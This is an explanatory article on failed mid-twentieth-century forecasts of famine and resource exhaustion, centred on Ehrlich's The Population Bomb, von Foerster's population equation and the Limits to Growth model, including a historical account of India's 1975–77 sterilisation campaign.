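# Failed predictions of famine and resource exhaustion, and their use against later environmental and AI warnings

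## The people, the forecasts and the terms

Around 1970 several well-known scientists and authors, most of them American, warned that the world's population was outgrowing its food and raw materials, and some gave dates. Famines did not occur on the scale they forecast, and several metals they expected to become scarce got cheaper during the 1980s. The two best-known texts are *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Critics have cited both ever since to dispute warnings about pollution and the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

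### Malthus and the post-war revival

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, made the underlying argument in 1798, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. He argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically, doubling repeatedly, while food grows only arithmetically, by the same amount each time. If both start at 1 and food grows by 1 each time the population doubles, then after eight doublings food stands at 9 and population at 256. In practice, he thought, people cannot outnumber their food for long, so famine, disease and war must keep reducing their numbers, and a better harvest only lets more children survive to share it. A "Malthusian" is someone who shares his view that population tends to outgrow the food or resources that support it. His argument did not hold up over the next century. World population rose from one billion to more than two, and farmers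 fed the additional people by cultivating new land and farming the old more heavily, as Time magazine observed after the Second World War.

By then, though, Time's writer could also point to a "new generation of Malthusians". Between 1938 and 1946 world food production had fallen by 5% while population had risen by 10%, leaving about 14% less food per person, which helps explain why the new Malthusians found readers. The most successful was William Vogt, an ornithologist whose *Road to Survival* (1948) became a best seller and, according to the pamphlet *Can the World Feed Itself?*, a Book of the Month Club selection. Vogt argued that the human population, like that of any other species, would crash if it exhausted its resources. He wanted people to use renewable resources at a sustainable rate and to cut demand to fit, either by accepting a lower standard of living or by having fewer children.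 Pierre Desrochers, a geographer and a severe critic of this tradition, reports at Econlib that Vogt expected famines within three decades in countries such as Britain, Japan and Germany. None of the three had suffered a famine by 1978.

Henry Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet* came out the same year. Osborn warned that chemical fertiliser could never replace the natural processes that keep soil fertile, but harvests rose over the following decades, largely because of fertiliser, along with better seed and irrigation. Ehrlich read Vogt as a student at the University of Pennsylvania, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Ehrlich's own book took its title from *The Population Bomb*, a 1954 pamphlet published by Hugh Moore, a businessman whom Vogt had also impressed.

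### Why famine looked likely in the 1960s

World population grew by about 1.5% a year in 1950–51 and by more than 2% a year in the early 1960s. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Growth Rates* attributes the rise to falling death rates. A population doubles in about 46 years at 1.5% and in 35 years at 2%. The growth rate peaked in 1963 and had dropped below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, but someone writing in 1968 had seen mostly the rise.

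In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to past population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026) revisited the date a month before it arrived, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Presumably nobody expected the population to become infinite. The curve showed that growth could not continue as it had, but not what would stop it.

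The monsoon failed in India in 1965. Lester Brown, a US Department of Agriculture analyst who was in Delhi that autumn, describes in The Globalist's *U.S.-India* (2014) how he inferred the size of the shortfall from indirect evidence. Diesel sales for irrigation pumps had nearly doubled. A lake where an embassy official used to shoot ducks was dry. An agronomist could no longer take soil samples because the soil crumbled out of his auger. Brown cabled his superiors. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Italy to the Department of State*, Secretary of Agriculture Freeman told President Lyndon Johnson that the harvest would drop by at least 10 million tons. That loss would cut the average Indian's grain from 174 to 152 kilograms a year, and "substantial starvation" would follow.

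The harvest was worse than that. It fell from a record 88 million tons to 72 million, according to Johnson's (1967) *Special Message to the Congress on Food for India* (Brown later put it at 77 million). The United States sent more than 8 million tons of grain, a fifth of its wheat crop by Brown's count, in some 600 ships. Johnson stopped the sailings whenever India fell behind on the farm reforms he had demanded in return. He told Congress that India had come through the year without famine. As early as March 1966, *Below the Wheatline* (Sarkar, 1966) reported from Delhi that foreign correspondents had flown in to film starving people, had found none, and were beginning to ask whether the Indian government had made a fuss about nothing. The harvest figures show that the shortage was real, but the visitors saw what looked like a false alarm because governments had acted on the warning and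 prevented a famine.

A second bad crop followed. In February 1967 Johnson told Congress that without imports of perhaps 10 million tons, more than 70 million Indians would come near famine, and that half the world's people faced the same problem. The brothers William and Paul Paddock went further that year in *Famine—1975!*. They proposed sorting hungry countries as army surgeons sort the wounded. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they placed Haiti and Egypt among those that nobody could save.

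The alarm in *The Population Bomb* was common opinion, at least in Washington, before the book appeared. Desrochers even says that the Ehrlichs stood out for their sales rather than their originality. President Johnson shared their alarm, but he said that the land could feed everyone if countries modernised their farms and adopted voluntary family planning. The Ehrlichs did not share that hope, and their book begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over."

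### The people

Paul Ehrlich was an entomologist who joined Stanford in 1959 and worked mainly on butterflies. In a 1964 paper with the botanist Peter Raven, he introduced the idea of co-evolution, in which species such as caterpillars and the plants they eat drive changes in each other. Danny Dorling, in his *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), is hard on Ehrlich's population work but considers that paper his most important. Anne Ehrlich, a conservation biologist, co-wrote many of his books, including *The Population Bomb*. Her name is missing from that book's cover because the publisher thought a book with a single author would get more attention.

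Donella Meadows, a biophysicist, was the principal author of *The Limits to Growth*, which has sold more than 9 million copies according to the Donella Meadows Project's *About Donella “Dana” Meadows*. Dennis Meadows, then her husband, led the team, and Jørgen Randers and William Behrens were the other two authors. The Meadowses had come to MIT to work with Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, a way of simulating how quantities such as population and capital feed back on one another. The team used system dynamics to build World3, a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution.

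The Club of Rome, which commissioned the report, is a private think tank that grew out of conversations between the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei and the Scottish scientist Alexander King. Commentators often treat the report as the Club's own work, and the Club of Rome (2026) has complained that many people confuse its history with the report's.

Julian Simon, an economist, became the best-known opponent of all of them. He argued that the only real limits were imagination and ingenuity, because people would keep inventing new materials and new ways to use old ones. This position became known as "cornucopian". In 2000, Ronald Bailey, a science journalist at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, compared the forecasts that scientists and activists had made around the first Earth Day, in 1970, with what had happened since.

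### From 1968 to 2026

Most of the dates below come from Kovarik's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (2026) and the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026).

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 1968 | In April, 36 European scientists meet in Rome and give the Club its name. *The Population Bomb* appears in May. Ehrlich co-founds the campaign group Zero Population Growth. |
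| 1970 | Ehrlich goes on *The Tonight Show* in February and again in April, just before the first Earth Day, and the book climbs the best-seller lists. Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yield wheat, receives the Nobel Peace Prize. |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth* appears. The United Nations holds its first conference on the human environment, in Stockholm. |
| 1980 | Simon and Ehrlich bet on the prices of five metals over the next ten years. |
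| 1990 | Ehrlich loses and sends Simon a cheque for $576.07. In the same year he wins a MacArthur Fellowship and the Crafoord Prize. |
| 1992, 2004 | Some of the authors of *The Limits to Growth* publish updates. |
| 2009 | Ehrlich says that *The Population Bomb* was "way too optimistic". |
| 2026 | Ehrlich dies in Palo Alto, California, on 13 March, aged 93. |

The argument continued after Ehrlich's death. On 18 November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to him, and Demsas (2026) attacked it two weeks later in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. She was angry partly because Ehrlich had favoured coercive sterilisation in India, where the government sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976–77. She also noticed that the tribute put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Such marks can cast doubt on whether the claims failed or on whether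 they were predictions, and Ehrlich had disputed both.

### Prediction, projection, scenario and conditional warning

A family is driving home at night with little fuel. The dashboard shows a range of 80 kilometres. This is a projection, the result of running a model forward on stated assumptions, in this case that the car keeps burning fuel at its recent rate. If the driver slows down, the figure rises, but that doesn't make the earlier figure wrong. The father makes a dated prediction that they will run out by ten o'clock, and at ten they will all know whether he was right. The daughter describes a scenario, an "if, then" account of a possible future, in which the next filling station is closed, there is no phone signal and they spend the night on the hard shoulder. She does not claim that this will happen. The mother gives a conditional warning that they will run out if they drive past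 the next station. She gives no date, and she claims only that driving past would lead to running out, not that either will happen.

These claims fail in different ways. The father is wrong if the engine is still running on the same tank at ten o'clock. The mother is wrong only if the family drives past the station without stopping and still gets home. If they stop and fill up, the evening doesn't test her warning, which makes her record hard to judge. A projection can rest on bad arithmetic or an unreasonable assumption, and a scenario can be far-fetched, but neither fails merely because the future turned out differently. People also tend to mix up these kinds of claim when they repeat them. A week later, one of the children may well tell friends that the car was supposed to stop after 80 kilometres.

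Freeman's telegram about India was a conditional warning that people would starve with that much less grain. *Famine—1975!* was a prediction. The makers of World3 said they were offering projections. Ehrlich is harder to classify because he did several of these things at once. In his book, he asks readers to remember that its stories "are just possibilities, not predictions", but in 1970, as Smithsonian magazine notes, he told CBS News that the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years".

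Criticisms of Ehrlich also vary in accuracy. A Washington Examiner columnist wrote in *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* that he had "prophesied" oceans without life by 1979. That date comes from "Eco-Catastrophe!", an imaginary history of the future that Ehrlich wrote for the magazine *Ramparts* in 1969, so the columnist presented a scenario as a prediction. The column also quotes him as saying in 1970 that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death during the next ten years, which is clearly a prediction.

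The failed forecasts matter beyond the history of ecology because people now use them against later warnings, by other people and on other subjects. This raises the logical question of whether a biologist's mistake about food in the 1970s is any evidence about a climate projection or a predicted date for an AI catastrophe. It also raises the factual question of whether audiences really stop listening after an early and famous warning fails. The answers may differ, since people can lose trust without good reason or keep it despite good reason to lose it.

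## The Population Bomb: how the famine forecast was made and why it failed

Paul Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb* at night over three weeks, according to Playboy's April 1970 interview with him. Few people noticed the book at first. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that it had sold more than 2 million copies by 1971. By then its opening lines were famous. They are much more certain in tone than the chapters that follow, and many later disputes about the book come from that difference.

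### The argument of 1968

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) estimated that humanity doubled about once every thousand years until 1650, then in 200 years, then in 80, and by 1968 was on course to double in 37. If that pace lasted another 900 years, there would be about 100 people on every square yard of land and sea. He called the assumption absurd and used it only to show that growth had to stop. He saw two ways this could happen: a "birth rate solution", in which people have fewer children, and a "death rate solution", in which war, famine and disease raise the death rate.

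He thought poor countries were heading for the second because medicine had cut deaths without cutting births. His main example was Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), which began using the insecticide DDT against malarial mosquitoes in 1946. Its death rate fell from 22 per thousand in 1945 to 10 in 1954. Many poor countries were doubling their populations every 20 to 35 years. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food, roads, power supply and doctors in that time just to stay as poor as it was. About 40% of the people in these countries were under 15 and had yet to have children.

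Ehrlich argued that food production began to fall behind population growth in about 1958. In 1966, after the Indian monsoon failed, the world had some 70 million more people than the year before and 2% less food per person. Harvests recovered in 1967, but he credited this largely to good weather. He rejected nearly all the proposed remedies. He argued that most unfarmed land was unfarmed for good reasons, and that some tropical soils harden into something like rock once cleared. He also noted that nobody knew how to farm the open sea and that protein grown on petroleum was still at the pilot stage.

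Ehrlich relied on two experts for his forecast about India. Raymond Ewell, a fertiliser specialist, expected the country to add 200 million people in thirteen years and could not see how it would feed them by 1980, though it might by 1990. Louis Bean, an agricultural economist, thought the 1967–68 harvest of about 93 to 95 million tons was the most India could produce. He gave odds of two to one that the next two or three harvests would fall between 88 and 96 million. An Indian diplomat hoped his country would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. Ehrlich called this a fantasy and wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who believed it.

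Ehrlich took his policy on food aid from the Paddock brothers, who proposed a system of triage. They put Libya among the countries that could manage alone, West Pakistan among those that American food might save, and India among those that were probably hopeless and should get no more. Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" but to adopt some version of this. William Paddock had put 1975 in the title of a book, but less than three years later he was vaguer about the date. In January 1970 The Milwaukee Journal (1970) reported him telling a Rotary club that famines were "absolutely inevitable" and would come "sooner or later".

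### Three scenarios and one prediction

Ehrlich offered three stories about the next fifteen years or so. In one, a hungry China fights the United States in Thailand, five Chinese bombs go off in the sea near California, and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, famine sweeps three continents, plague kills 65% of the starving Egyptians, a Los Angeles smog kills 90,000 people, and a nuclear war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. He called the third one cheerful. The United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, a future pope approves of abortion, and perhaps half a billion people starve before the "major die-back" ends around 1985. (He described half a billion as a fifth of the world's population. It was about a seventh, as he had correctly written a few pages earlier.)

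Ehrlich said plainly that none of his three scenarios would come true as stated, and critics who quote them as forecasts usually leave this out. But the disclaimer covers only the scenarios' plots. In a comment on *Pure political smear from Walter Williams* (2011), a blog post by Ehrlich's defender Ed Darrell, James Hanley used Ehrlich's text to point out that all three include mass famine and differ only in how disaster unfolds. Elsewhere Ehrlich made two dated predictions without any "if". He wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever crash programmes anyone began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

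### What he said afterwards, and what he did not

Even the opening lines circulate in several versions. Goldberg (2026), in a newspaper column written after Ehrlich's death, dates the famines to "the 1970s and 1980s". That wording comes from a later edition and extends the original forecast by ten years. The John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank, adds "(including Americans)", which is not in the 1968 opening. PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, credits Ehrlich with Ewell's line about feeding 200 million more Indians by 1980.

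The most repeated error is the claim that Ehrlich forecast 65 million American deaths from starvation. Walter Williams, an economist and columnist, wrote in 1999 that Ehrlich had predicted these deaths for the 1980s and a US population of 22.6 million by 1999. American Experiment's *Why is anyone still taking Paul Ehrlich seriously?* repeats the population figure. Haberman's article for Retro Report repeats the death toll but moves it to the 1970s, and Econlib (2015) quotes Haberman. Alex Cull, a reader of Darrell's blog, found both numbers in "Looking Backward from 2000 A.D.", which Ehrlich wrote for *The Progressive* in 1970 as a report to the president by an invented cabinet secretary. In the story, a virus kills another 125 million Americans. Cull found the piece interesting but highly improbable, and said that if he had to choose he would call it a scenario.

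"Eco-Catastrophe!", Ehrlich's 1969 story about the death of the oceans, has also been treated as a prediction. The John Locke Foundation includes the story's 1973 smog disasters, which kill 200,000 people in New York and Los Angeles, in a list of Ehrlich's predictions. But the Author Wars bibliographic database classes the work as short fiction, and *Best SF: 1969* reprinted it.

Other remarks are his own, though sources disagree about the dates. Ridley, a British science writer, dates Ehrlich's offer of "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000" to a speech in September 1971. Woudhuysen's *Paul Ehrlich and the madness of climate alarmists* quotes a magazine editor who reported the same words from a visit to London in 1969. Ehrlich may have used the line twice. Even money means a probability of one half, so England's survival alone does not show that he was wrong to offer it,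 but few people would now call those odds reasonable.

Ehrlich's statement that "the end" would come within 15 years has a similar problem, because sources date it differently. Smithsonian magazine and Haberman date it to 1970, but the caption on the CBS clip in Retro Report's own transcript reads 1 January 1979. The deadline was either 1985 or 1994, and the prediction failed either way, since he defined the end as "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity". He was more careful on another CBS broadcast, dated 27 December 1970, when he said that if population growth and pollution went on as they were, he found it hard to picture things holding together for more than another decade or so.

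In the Playboy interview, taped the day after the first Earth Day, Ehrlich said that air pollution "could very easily" change the weather and bring mass starvation to the United States within two decades, perhaps within five years. Because he said only that this could happen, the fact that it didn't does not strictly refute him. He also hedged his forecast about water in The Population Bomb, writing that the country would be "dying of thirst" in 1984 if trends continued. He expected it to need 600 billion gallons a day by then. Withdrawals peaked around 1980 at well under 450 billion gallons a day and then declined.

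Leaving out the fiction barely weakens a critic's case, because the dated predictions Ehrlich made in his own voice were wrong by a wide margin.

### The forecast against the record

Darrell posted a list of famine deaths in Ehrlich's defence. He gave no source, but the figures match those in the development economist Stephen Devereux's 2000 survey of twentieth-century famines. The list gives 1.5 million deaths in Bangladesh in 1974, 1.5 to 2 million in Cambodia in 1979, 200,000 to 500,000 in Ethiopia, 130,000 in the Indian state of Maharashtra, 101,000 in the Sahel and 20,000 in Somalia. The total for the 1970s is between 3.5 and 4.3 million. The Biafran famine in Nigeria, mostly in 1968 and 1969, killed about another million. Darrell's list omits Angola and Zaire, where nobody can separate deaths from hunger and deaths from war, but no plausible correction brings the total near 200 million,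 the least that "hundreds of millions" can mean. In the 1980s, famines killed between one and two million people, most of them in Ethiopia and Sudan.

The worst famine of the century had already happened by the time of the forecast. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused between 15 and 45 million deaths in China in 1959–61, so famine killed far more people in the decade before the forecast than in the decade it covered.

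| Subject | Expectation in 1968 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Famine deaths in the 1970s | Hundreds of millions | About 3.5 to 4.3 million |
| World death rate | A substantial increase | Fell from about 12 per thousand in 1970 to about 10 in 1980 |
| Indian grain harvest, next two to three years (Bean) | 88 to 96 million tons, at odds of two to one | 94 million, then 99.5 million, then 108 million |
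| India in 1980 (Ewell) | 200 million more people and no way to feed them | Nearly 200 million more people, 130 million tons of grain, no general famine |
| Costa Rica's population, 1966 to 1983 | Doubles if the trend continues | Grew by a little over half |
| Time for world population to double from its 1968 level | 37 years | About 43 years |

The death rate is the clearest test in the table because it does not depend on how starvation is defined. It fell throughout the period when Ehrlich had said nothing could stop it from rising.

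Food per person improved, but more slowly and less evenly than people now tend to remember. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the supply in developing countries rose from about 2,050 calories per person a day in the mid-1960s to 2,150 in the mid-1970s and 2,450 in the mid-1980s. In South Asia it fell slightly, from about 2,020 to 1,990, before it rose. In sub-Saharan Africa it barely changed for twenty years. India's grain harvest per head was only slightly higher in 1980–81 than in the record year before the drought of 1965, though there was far less danger of losing the crop. Gita Sen, a development economist, told Retro Report that the Green Revolution came with a boom and that India "has never looked back", which is true of the total harvest.

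An article in The New York Review of Books cited a projection that India's population would grow 2.9-fold in the fifty years after 1961, while its food supply could grow at most 2.74-fold. The projection was nearly right about the size of each increase but wrong about which would be larger. Population grew 2.76-fold, according to the Indian census, and grain output grew 2.98-fold, according to official harvest figures.

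### Why the harvests grew

Traditional wheat grows tall, and if a farmer gives it a lot of fertiliser, the heavy heads pull the stalks over. Norman Borlaug's team in Mexico bred short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could carry the extra grain. These varieties also ripened in a wide range of climates and day lengths, so seed from Mexico grew in Punjab. With irrigation and fertiliser, farmers could at least double their yields. India's wheat harvest rose from 12 million tons in 1964–65 to 36 million in 1980–81. The average Indian had 174 kilograms of grain a year before the drought, and at that rate the extra 24 million tons would feed almost 140 million people.

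Ehrlich knew about these varieties and thought they had the "highest potential" of any current programme for reducing the coming famines. He quoted Lester Brown's estimate that farmers had planted 16 million acres of them in 1967–68, and William Paddock's fear that some unknown disease would strike a crop that India had tested so little. He concluded that it would be wise to accept the pessimistic estimates until the new seed had proved itself. That rule is reasonable for a planner deciding how much grain to store, but it is a poor basis for telling readers that the battle is over.

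Ehrlich also underrated trade and relief. Wheat prices roughly tripled between 1972 and 1974, after the Soviet Union bought up American grain and several harvests failed, and for a while the forecast looked as if it might be coming true. India had stopped taking American food aid at the end of 1971, as its diplomat had hoped, but had to import again after a drought. In Maharashtra, the state hit hardest, the government employed close to 5 million people on public works at the peak in 1973 so that they could buy food. Some scholars doubt that the 130,000 deaths Devereux lists there occurred. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per head in the famine year of 1974 than in the years around it, but floods had put labourers out of work just as rice prices soared. Devereux attributed the decade's other famines mainly to drought or war. Ehrlich's method of dividing food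 by people would not have identified most of the places where people starved.

### Why births fell, and von Foerster's equation

Ehrlich told Playboy that "we've tried family planning and we know it doesn't work". He argued that couples in poor countries wanted large families, so contraceptives would only help them have the large families they wanted. He knew that births had fallen in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, but wrote that it would be foolish to count on the same in the rest of Asia, Africa or Latin America. Over the next decades, births also fell in most of Asia and Latin America. Women worldwide had about five children each in 1968, fewer than four by 1980 and a little over two today. In Bangladesh, which is poor, Muslim and mostly rural, the number fell from nearly seven to about two without compulsory limits. New Security Beat concludes that most people with the means to choose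 will have fewer children than their parents had.

The same change ruined von Foerster's 1960 forecast of an infinite population. He and his colleagues had fitted this formula to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year, with a decimal for the part of the year that has passed. For the start of 2000, the bracket is 26.87, which becomes 26.0 when raised to the power 0.99. Dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives a population of 6.9 billion, compared with a real figure of about 6.1 billion. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the bracket approaches zero and N grows without limit.

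Under ordinary compound growth, a population that grows by 2% a year gets very large but is finite on every date. In von Foerster's formula the growth rate keeps rising, because it is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the date when the population becomes infinite. That gives 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The idea behind the formula was that a larger population cooperates better and so removes more of the obstacles to its own growth. The formula described past growth quite well. For some years it even underestimated the population, giving 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were already 4.1 billion.

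Von Foerster's formula failed because the population growth rate peaked in 1963, three years after publication, and then fell as couples had fewer children. The formula gives 26.6 billion people for 2020, when the actual population was 7.8 billion. As DeGeurin points out, von Foerster had assumed that human ingenuity would keep people fed, and he expected their descendants to be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. He was right about food but did not foresee the fall in births. Ehrlich's experts came close to predicting India's 1980 population, but they were wrong about whether the country could feed it. Both had extended a past trend without a reason to think that its cause would last.

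### Did the warning prevent the famine?

Ehrlich's defenders argue that his warning succeeded, because people acted on it and so prevented the famine. Darrell compared it to a Coast Guard storm warning, writing that nobody complains that too few people drowned when the boats stay in harbour.

A warning can help prevent a famine, as it did in India in 1966, when officials saw the shortage coming and ships full of American wheat arrived in time. But a storm warning tells sailors how to stay safe, while Ehrlich had written in *The Population Bomb* that the famines would come whatever anyone did, so it is hard to credit his book with preventing them. Another of Darrell's readers made this objection at once.

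Ehrlich's book also came too late to have set any of this in motion. Borlaug had started work in Mexico in 1944. In 1966 the International Rice Research Institute released IR8, its first famous variety, and India bought 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed. In the spring of 1968, as the book went on sale, Indian farmers harvested a record wheat crop of more than 16 million tons, and officials in some districts closed schools to store the grain in them. If any warning deserves credit for the seed, it is the alarm of the 1940s, 1950s and early 1960s, which led foundations and governments to pay for plant breeding. Borlaug shared some of that alarm, and in his Nobel lecture he called the Green Revolution a temporary success that population growth could still undo.

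The book probably did little to prevent famine by reducing births. It probably did win support for birth control. Ehrlich told Retro Report that his campaign, Zero Population Growth, grew from 600 members to 60,000 after his appearances on *The Tonight Show*. But these were Americans, who were not at risk of starving, and their birth rate had been falling since the late 1950s. Fewer births in 1970 would also have saved very little grain by 1975. Ehrlich himself had written that even drastic population control needs "decades to work".

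### The Ehrlichs look back

Paul and Anne Ehrlich answered their critics in a 2009 article, "The Population Bomb Revisited". They conceded that the book's scenarios had been far off, especially in their timing, and that they had underestimated how resilient the world was. Using scenarios at all, they wrote, was perhaps the book's "biggest tactical error", because critics had treated them as predictions ever since. The Ehrlichs were less apologetic about hunger, estimating that it and related diseases had killed some 300 million people since 1968. They thought the book's most serious flaw was that it was much too optimistic about the future, since it barely discussed climate change and other dangers that scientists came to understand later.

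The complaint about the scenarios was fair, as the history of the 65 million shows. But the figure of 300 million, spread over 41 years, comes to about 7 million deaths a year, mostly of small children whom poor diets had left too weak to survive diarrhoea or measles. These deaths were real, and far too few people paid attention to them, though they were also happening before 1968. In the book, Ehrlich had cited one estimate of 3.5 million starvation deaths a year and another of 5 million Indian children a year dying of malnutrition, and he expected things to get much worse from there. He had predicted famines in one decade and a rising death rate. The 300 million deaths fit his "hundreds of millions" only if that decade is extended to four and chronic malnutrition is counted as famine.

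Critics did not see this as an admission of error. Calling the scenarios a tactical error admits only that the way they were presented gave opponents an opening. The famine forecast was separate from the scenarios, and the article did not withdraw it. If a forecaster can respond to a predicted disaster that does not happen by saying he was too hopeful, no outcome could count against him.

Ehrlich went further a few years later, telling Retro Report on camera that timing means something different to an ecologist than to the average person, and that his language today would be "even more apocalyptic". He also admitted that he had expressed more certainty than he would now, "because I was trying to bring people to get something done". Stewart Brand, a former student who had once organised a public fast against overpopulation, asked how many years must pass without the world ending before one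 concludes that the reasoning was wrong, but Ehrlich never named a number.

### Sterilisation in India

The last chapter of the 1968 book is titled "What If I'm Wrong?". Ehrlich answered with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a mistaken believer loses nothing. If he was wrong about famine, he wrote, people would "still be better fed, better housed, and happier, thanks to our efforts".

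This holds only if the efforts do no harm, and two of the measures he favoured would have done harm. He wanted the United States to apply triage, and India was the Paddocks' leading candidate for abandonment. In 1968 India still imported almost 6 million tons of grain, enough to feed more than 30 million people for a year. He also regretted that the United States had not pressed India to sterilise every man with three or more children. He wrote that it should have sent doctors, vehicles and helicopters, and he called this "coercion in a good cause".

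India did something similar seven years later. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no office, took up sterilisation as his own cause, and state governments set quotas. Surgeons performed about 2.7 million sterilisations in 1975–76 and more than 8 million the next year, mostly vasectomies. Officials withheld housing, ration cards, licences and salaries from people who refused or who failed to bring in enough others, and in some places the police rounded men up. Nobody knows how many of the patients freely agreed. A government commission later counted 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people.

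Smithsonian magazine overstates the book's influence, at least in India, when it says in a subtitle that the book "triggered a wave of repression around the world". India's government had run a birth control programme since 1951, and the plan to sterilise fathers of three, which Ehrlich endorsed, came from an Indian official, Sripati Chandrasekhar, before the book appeared. The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), blames an international movement of foundations, UN agencies, the World Bank and Western governments, which had spent two decades telling poor countries that their birth rates were an emergency and had paid for programmes with numerical targets. Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president, visited India during the campaign and praised it for acting at last. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo, who worked through the records of one Delhi housing colony, found more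 local causes. Minor officials had quotas to fill, and poor families could keep a plot of land by producing a sterilisation certificate, which some obtained by paying an even poorer man to have the operation.

Ehrlich contributed by making such measures respectable to a large audience. Gita Sen thinks his message appealed to India's middle classes because they preferred to believe that people were poor from having too many children. Adrienne Germain, a women's health advocate whom the book had at first persuaded, told Retro Report that once people define the problem as Ehrlich did, coercion somewhere is almost inevitable.

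Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost, partly because of the sterilisations. The number of operations fell below a million the following year, and for some time afterwards many Indians avoided all family planning clinics, including voluntary ones.

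## The Limits to Growth: what it projected and what critics said it predicted

Ehrlich was criticized for the rest of his life for writing that mass famine was certain. The MIT team behind *The Limits to Growth* wrote several times that they were not making predictions, yet many people know them for predicting that oil would run out in 1992. They presented the book at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972. Hecox writes in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the popular press concentrated on the book's "dire predictions of future world collapse".

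### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used World3, a set of equations that a computer works through step by step from 1900 to 2100. The equations describe about a hundred ways in which population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution affect one another, with a number or a curve for each. Conditions at each step determine the births, deaths, harvests and investment that produce the conditions at the next. The results for 1900 to 1970 roughly matched history.

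Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who grow up and have children of their own. More factories make more goods, including machines for new factories. Each loop produces exponential growth, as compound interest does. Other loops hold growth back. Factories wear out. If population grows faster than the harvest, food per person falls and the death rate rises. As miners use up the best ores, industry needs more capital to get the same amount of metal, which leaves less for new factories. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests.

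If these restraints acted at once, growth would slow and level off, but in World3 they act late. The team illustrated such delays with a separate model of the insecticide DDT, which passes from fields through air, sea and plankton into fish. In that model, if the world had started to cut its use of DDT in 1970 and stopped by 2000, the amount in fish would still have risen for more than ten years and would not have returned to its 1970 level until 1995. Population can also keep growing for as long as 70 years after couples start having only two children, because so many young people have yet to become parents. Such delays do little harm when things change slowly. But when industry and population double every few decades, they can rise far above a sustainable level before anyone notices the damage, and then they fall. The team called this "overshoot and collapse".

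The model is very simple for its subject, with one average population, one resource that stands for every metal and fuel, one class of long-lived pollutants, and no countries, trade or politics. *The Limits to Growth* compares its aim to describing the path of a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but saying how high it will go or when it will land takes much better information.

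### The standard run and the eleven others

In what they called the standard run, the team assumed that people would go on behaving as they had for the past hundred years, and that the world of 1970 had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. In the run, growth continues for some decades. Then the remaining ores get poorer, and mining takes more and more of industry's capital. Eventually new investment can't replace factories as fast as they wear out, and industrial output falls. Farms and hospitals decline with it, because they depend on industry for fertiliser, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, which makes the shortages worse, until lack of food and medical care drives up the death rate.

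The team left the numbers off the vertical axes of their graphs and wrote that the exact timing of these events was "not meaningful". But readers could still see roughly when the curves turned. In a hostile New York Times review, also titled *The Limits to Growth*, Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) put the fall in income per person at around 2020 and the fall in population a few decades later.

The other eleven runs change the assumptions. Most of the changes start in 1975.

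| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resources run down, and industry and then population decline |
| Twice the resources | Pollution ends growth |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new material by three quarters | Pollution ends growth |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut by three quarters | Food shortage ends growth |
| The same, with crop yields also doubled | Pollution ends growth, because industry expands so much |
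| Perfect voluntary birth control instead of doubled yields | Food shortage ends growth, about 20 years later than without it |
| All these measures together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution end growth before 2100 |
| Births held equal to deaths, with no other change | Industry booms, then runs short of resources |
| Births held equal to deaths, and industrial capital held constant from 1985 | Stable for a time, then resource shortages reduce output |
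| Population and capital both held constant, with recycling, pollution control, soil care, longer-lasting equipment and more services | No collapse |
| The same measures, but with two-child families by choice and a gentler brake on industry | No collapse, with more people and a lower standard of living |
| The same as the previous run, but starting in 2000 | Severe depletion of resources and more pollution |

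In the first seven runs, nobody tries to limit growth itself, and all seven end in collapse. The team's main argument was that each technical remedy removes one obstacle, and growth continues until it meets another. They supported recycling, contraception and pollution control, but thought these would work only if people also decided to stop expanding population and industry.

In the better of the two runs without collapse, the average income is about $1,800 a year, three times the world average and about the same as the European average when the book came out. Life expectancy is nearly 70. The team treated the policies behind this run as a computer experiment and did not think any government could introduce them all by 1975.

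### The mineral table

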